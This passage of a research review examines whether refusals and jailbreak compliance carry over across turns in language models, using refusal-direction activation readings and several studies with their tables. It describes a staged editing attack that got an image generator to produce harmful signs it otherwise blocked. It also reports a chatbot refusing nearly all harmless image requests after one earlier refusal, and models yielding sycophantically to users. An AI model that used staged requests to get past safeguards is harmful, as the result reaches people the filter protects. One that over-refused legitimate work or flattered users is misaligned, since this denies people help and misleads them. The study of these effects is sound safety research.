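The result in the first row is nearly guaranteed, because adding the whole difference replaces the activations at the last 21 tokens with those of the statement. The other rows are more informative. The question starts with a lower refusal reading than the affirmed question, so the same addition restores refusal only when more is added along the refusal direction. The model seems to refuse once the refusal signal passes a threshold, at least in these 13 cases, which were chosen because they show the mismatch.

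The refusal reading probably also reflects grammar. The prompts used to compute the refusal direction included each scene as both a statement and a question, and the model refuses statements more often, so refused and accepted prompts differ partly in sentence form. From layer 46 onward, the change from statement to question had a cosine similarity of about −0.6 with the refusal direction. The reading fell in 99 of 105 samples, and some of that fall may come from the change in sentence form.

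A signal that drops and then returns only part of the way resembles Nardo's pattern. But the model wrote nothing between the question and the "Yes.", so none of its own behaviour could serve as evidence of its character. There is also no reason to expect a complete return, since a question with an answer is a different text from a statement. To show that the effect is lopsided, the researchers would need to test the opposite sequence, such as a statement followed by a retraction, and compare how far each addition moves the signal.

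One part of the study does spread the message over several requests. Xu and colleagues asked an image generator, gpt-image-2, for signs carrying harmful claims, using 300 cases that it had blocked in an earlier screening. When they asked again for the plain statement, it returned 49 images. When they built the image in stages, it returned 118 signs with the claim as a question, and 102 images after a final edit added a check mark. Of these, 93 endorsed the original claim. The generator therefore usually allowed the edit that completed a message it usually blocks. The researchers had no access to its activations or filters, so they could not tell whether the safeguard had weakened or never evaluated the completed message.

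### A refusal that spread to harmless requests

The clearest case of a persisting refusal comes from a commercial product. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) reports 40 conversations run by hand in the ChatGPT web interface, which identified itself as GPT-5.1. In 30 of them, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked property photograph and asked ChatGPT to remove the text. ChatGPT refused. He then asked for a new picture of the same room, an alternative ChatGPT sometimes suggested, and it refused again. Next he sent four harmless image requests, including one for a coffee cup on a table, and asked for a short Python function.

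ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 harmless image requests. In ten control conversations with no photograph and no earlier refusal, it refused none of the 40 requests. It wrote the Python function in every conversation.

This effect is much larger than the slight trace that Nardo's argument predicts for a refusal. However, the refusals may not come from the language model. DeVilling suggests that the product may set a flag for the rest of the conversation after a copyright violation, or that it may pass the whole conversation to an image filter, which then misjudges the new request. He could not inspect the system to test either explanation. The four successful images are slight evidence against a strict flag. In 13 conversations, ChatGPT attributed the block to the earlier requests, but a model's account of why a product refused a request is weak evidence about how the product works.

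The success of the text request is consistent with a separate image filter, but it is a poor test of whether the model had become more inclined to refuse. Almost no model would refuse to write a mortgage calculator, so the request could succeed either way. A borderline text request would have been more informative. The controls lacked both the photograph and the refusals, so the photograph alone could have set off the filter. A conversation with the same upload and a permitted question about it would separate the effect of the photograph from that of the refusals.

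DeVilling reports no decay over about ten minutes, with refusal rates of 96% to 98% in each period. This finding is less secure than the main one because he did not systematically record timings for the first 20 conversations, yet the analysis covers all 120 requests. The refusals in his three periods also add up to 117 instead of 116. Only a new conversation reliably restored image generation, which is consistent with either a flag or a filter that processes the conversation.

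### An unrelated refusal before a borderline question

A language model's tendency to keep refusing is easier to study through text alone. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, by Til Jordan, ended every conversation by asking for a negative opinion about one member of a class of institutions, such as the most complacent advertising agency. In one condition, the model first received a much more extreme demand about a different class: to rank every member, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. The models usually declined it. In another, the model first answered a factual question on the same topic as the final one.

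The table gives the share of final questions answered when asked directly, and the change in percentage points after each kind of first turn. Each rate comes from 60 questions, each asked ten times.

| Model | Asked directly | After an unrelated refusal | After a harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 27.2% | +16.8 | −18.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | +10.7 | −6.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | +0.3 | −3.7 |
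| Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | −6.5 | −15.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | −11.8 | −10.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | −12.8 | −34.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | −23.8 | −17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | −25.8 | −24.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | −30.5 | −29.5 |

By the study's count, compliance fell on seven models and rose on two. For two of the seven, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, the change was not distinguishable from zero, so the unrelated refusal clearly lowered compliance on five models.

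Even on those five, refusing may not be the cause. A harmless answered question lowered compliance on all nine models, and on five of them by more than the refusal did. On Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, either first turn brought compliance below 1%, so any further difference would not be visible. The comparison is also uneven, because the harmless question shared the final question's topic and the refused demand did not. Jordan points out that there was no harmless first turn on an unrelated topic, so the effect of changing the subject can't be separated from the effect of a refusal.

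A second experiment in the same study used requests from public benchmarks that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most of them asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. A harmless first turn made little difference, but an earlier refusal lowered compliance in all five models with at least 20 requests. The falls, calculated from the study's reported differences, range from about 6 points in Haiku 4.5 to 28 in Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 5 had answered more opinion questions after a refusal, but its compliance with these requests fell by about 17 points.

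Refusal therefore carries over on requests of this kind, and simply having an earlier turn does not explain it. There is less evidence than in the first experiment, with one conversation per request and condition and only 30 requests for Opus 5. The earlier refusal came from the same benchmark and category as the final request, so the two were more closely related than in the opinion test. Jordan left openly harmful requests out of the conversations, so the result applies only to borderline ones.

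The same study gives some support to Nardo's view that compliance has a stronger influence than refusal. In another condition, the extreme demand about the same institutions came before the final question. Opus 5 answered the final question 42.3% of the time after fully refusing that demand, and at least 97% of the time when it had not fully refused, often because it had supplied part of the ranking. The gap partly reflects the questions themselves, since a model that will rank a class of institutions is probably also willing to pick one of them.

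Jordan, Meincke and colleagues (2026) found that scripting an earlier act of compliance raised GPT-5 mini's non-refusal rate on objectionable requests from 32.7% to 65.8%. This 33-point gain is more than twice the 12.8-point drop that an unrelated refusal caused in the same model. But the requests differed, and the scripted compliance was a first step towards the final request, while the refusal was unrelated to it.

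### Returning to the well-behaved character

The collapse conjecture also requires that models seldom recover. In the conversation that Lu and colleagues followed, Qwen returned to its default persona after a few ordinary questions, which counts against this. They describe the return as evidence of an "Assistant attractor", the reverse of Nardo's proposal. The model's position also stopped dropping when the user went back to requests that had moved it before. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports a similar tendency in models with assigned personas. These models were at first more likely to follow harmful requests than the same models without a persona, but they refused more of these requests as conversations grew longer, approaching the behaviour of models without a persona. Assigned personas are not jailbreaks, however, and part of the change may be a general rise in refusals, because in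 some conversations the models also refused more harmless requests.

Evidence for the conjecture comes from cases where the pressure stays in the context. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. After a user pressed a false answer, the researchers left the whole exchange in place and told the model to ignore the pressure and answer factually. This instruction often reduced the effect but did not reliably restore the answers the model gave in a clean conversation. The result varied by model and dataset, and larger Qwen models did not consistently solve the problem. Salmani and Lewis found that a model's replies kept getting less safe after a simulated user's messages became milder, though the user never dropped the harmful goal.

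These results conflict less than they seem to, because the later turns contained different things. Lu's user asked for ordinary explanations, while Salmani and Lewis's user kept pursuing the same goal. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, a single instruction had to outweigh the whole conversation history. A model may therefore recover when new text gives it something else to respond to, but stay affected when that text refers back to what came before. Nardo's argument does not include this condition, since harmless turns should barely change the odds between the two characters.

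A harmful answer makes further harmful answers on the same subject much more likely, which supports one half of the lopsided claim. The other half, that a refusal leaves little trace, fits the evidence poorly. Earlier refusals lowered compliance with borderline benchmark requests, and inserted refusals did the same in the jailbreak conversations of Li, Zhang and colleagues. For unrelated requests, the behavioural evidence even suggests that refusal carries over more than compliance, because Yang, Xiao and colleagues found that after most jailbreaks models comply about as often as they do in a fresh conversation.

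Nobody has measured how far a model's internal refusal signal on an unrelated harmful request falls after a harmful answer, or how far it rises after a refusal. Counting refusals would be a poor test, because a model that already refuses nearly every plain harmful request has little room to refuse more often. The projection of its activations onto the refusal direction does not have that ceiling. If the effect is lopsided, as Nardo supposed, the projection should fall several times as much after a jailbreak that ends in a harmful answer as it rises after the same jailbreak ends in a refusal, and the fall should persist through the harmless turns that follow.
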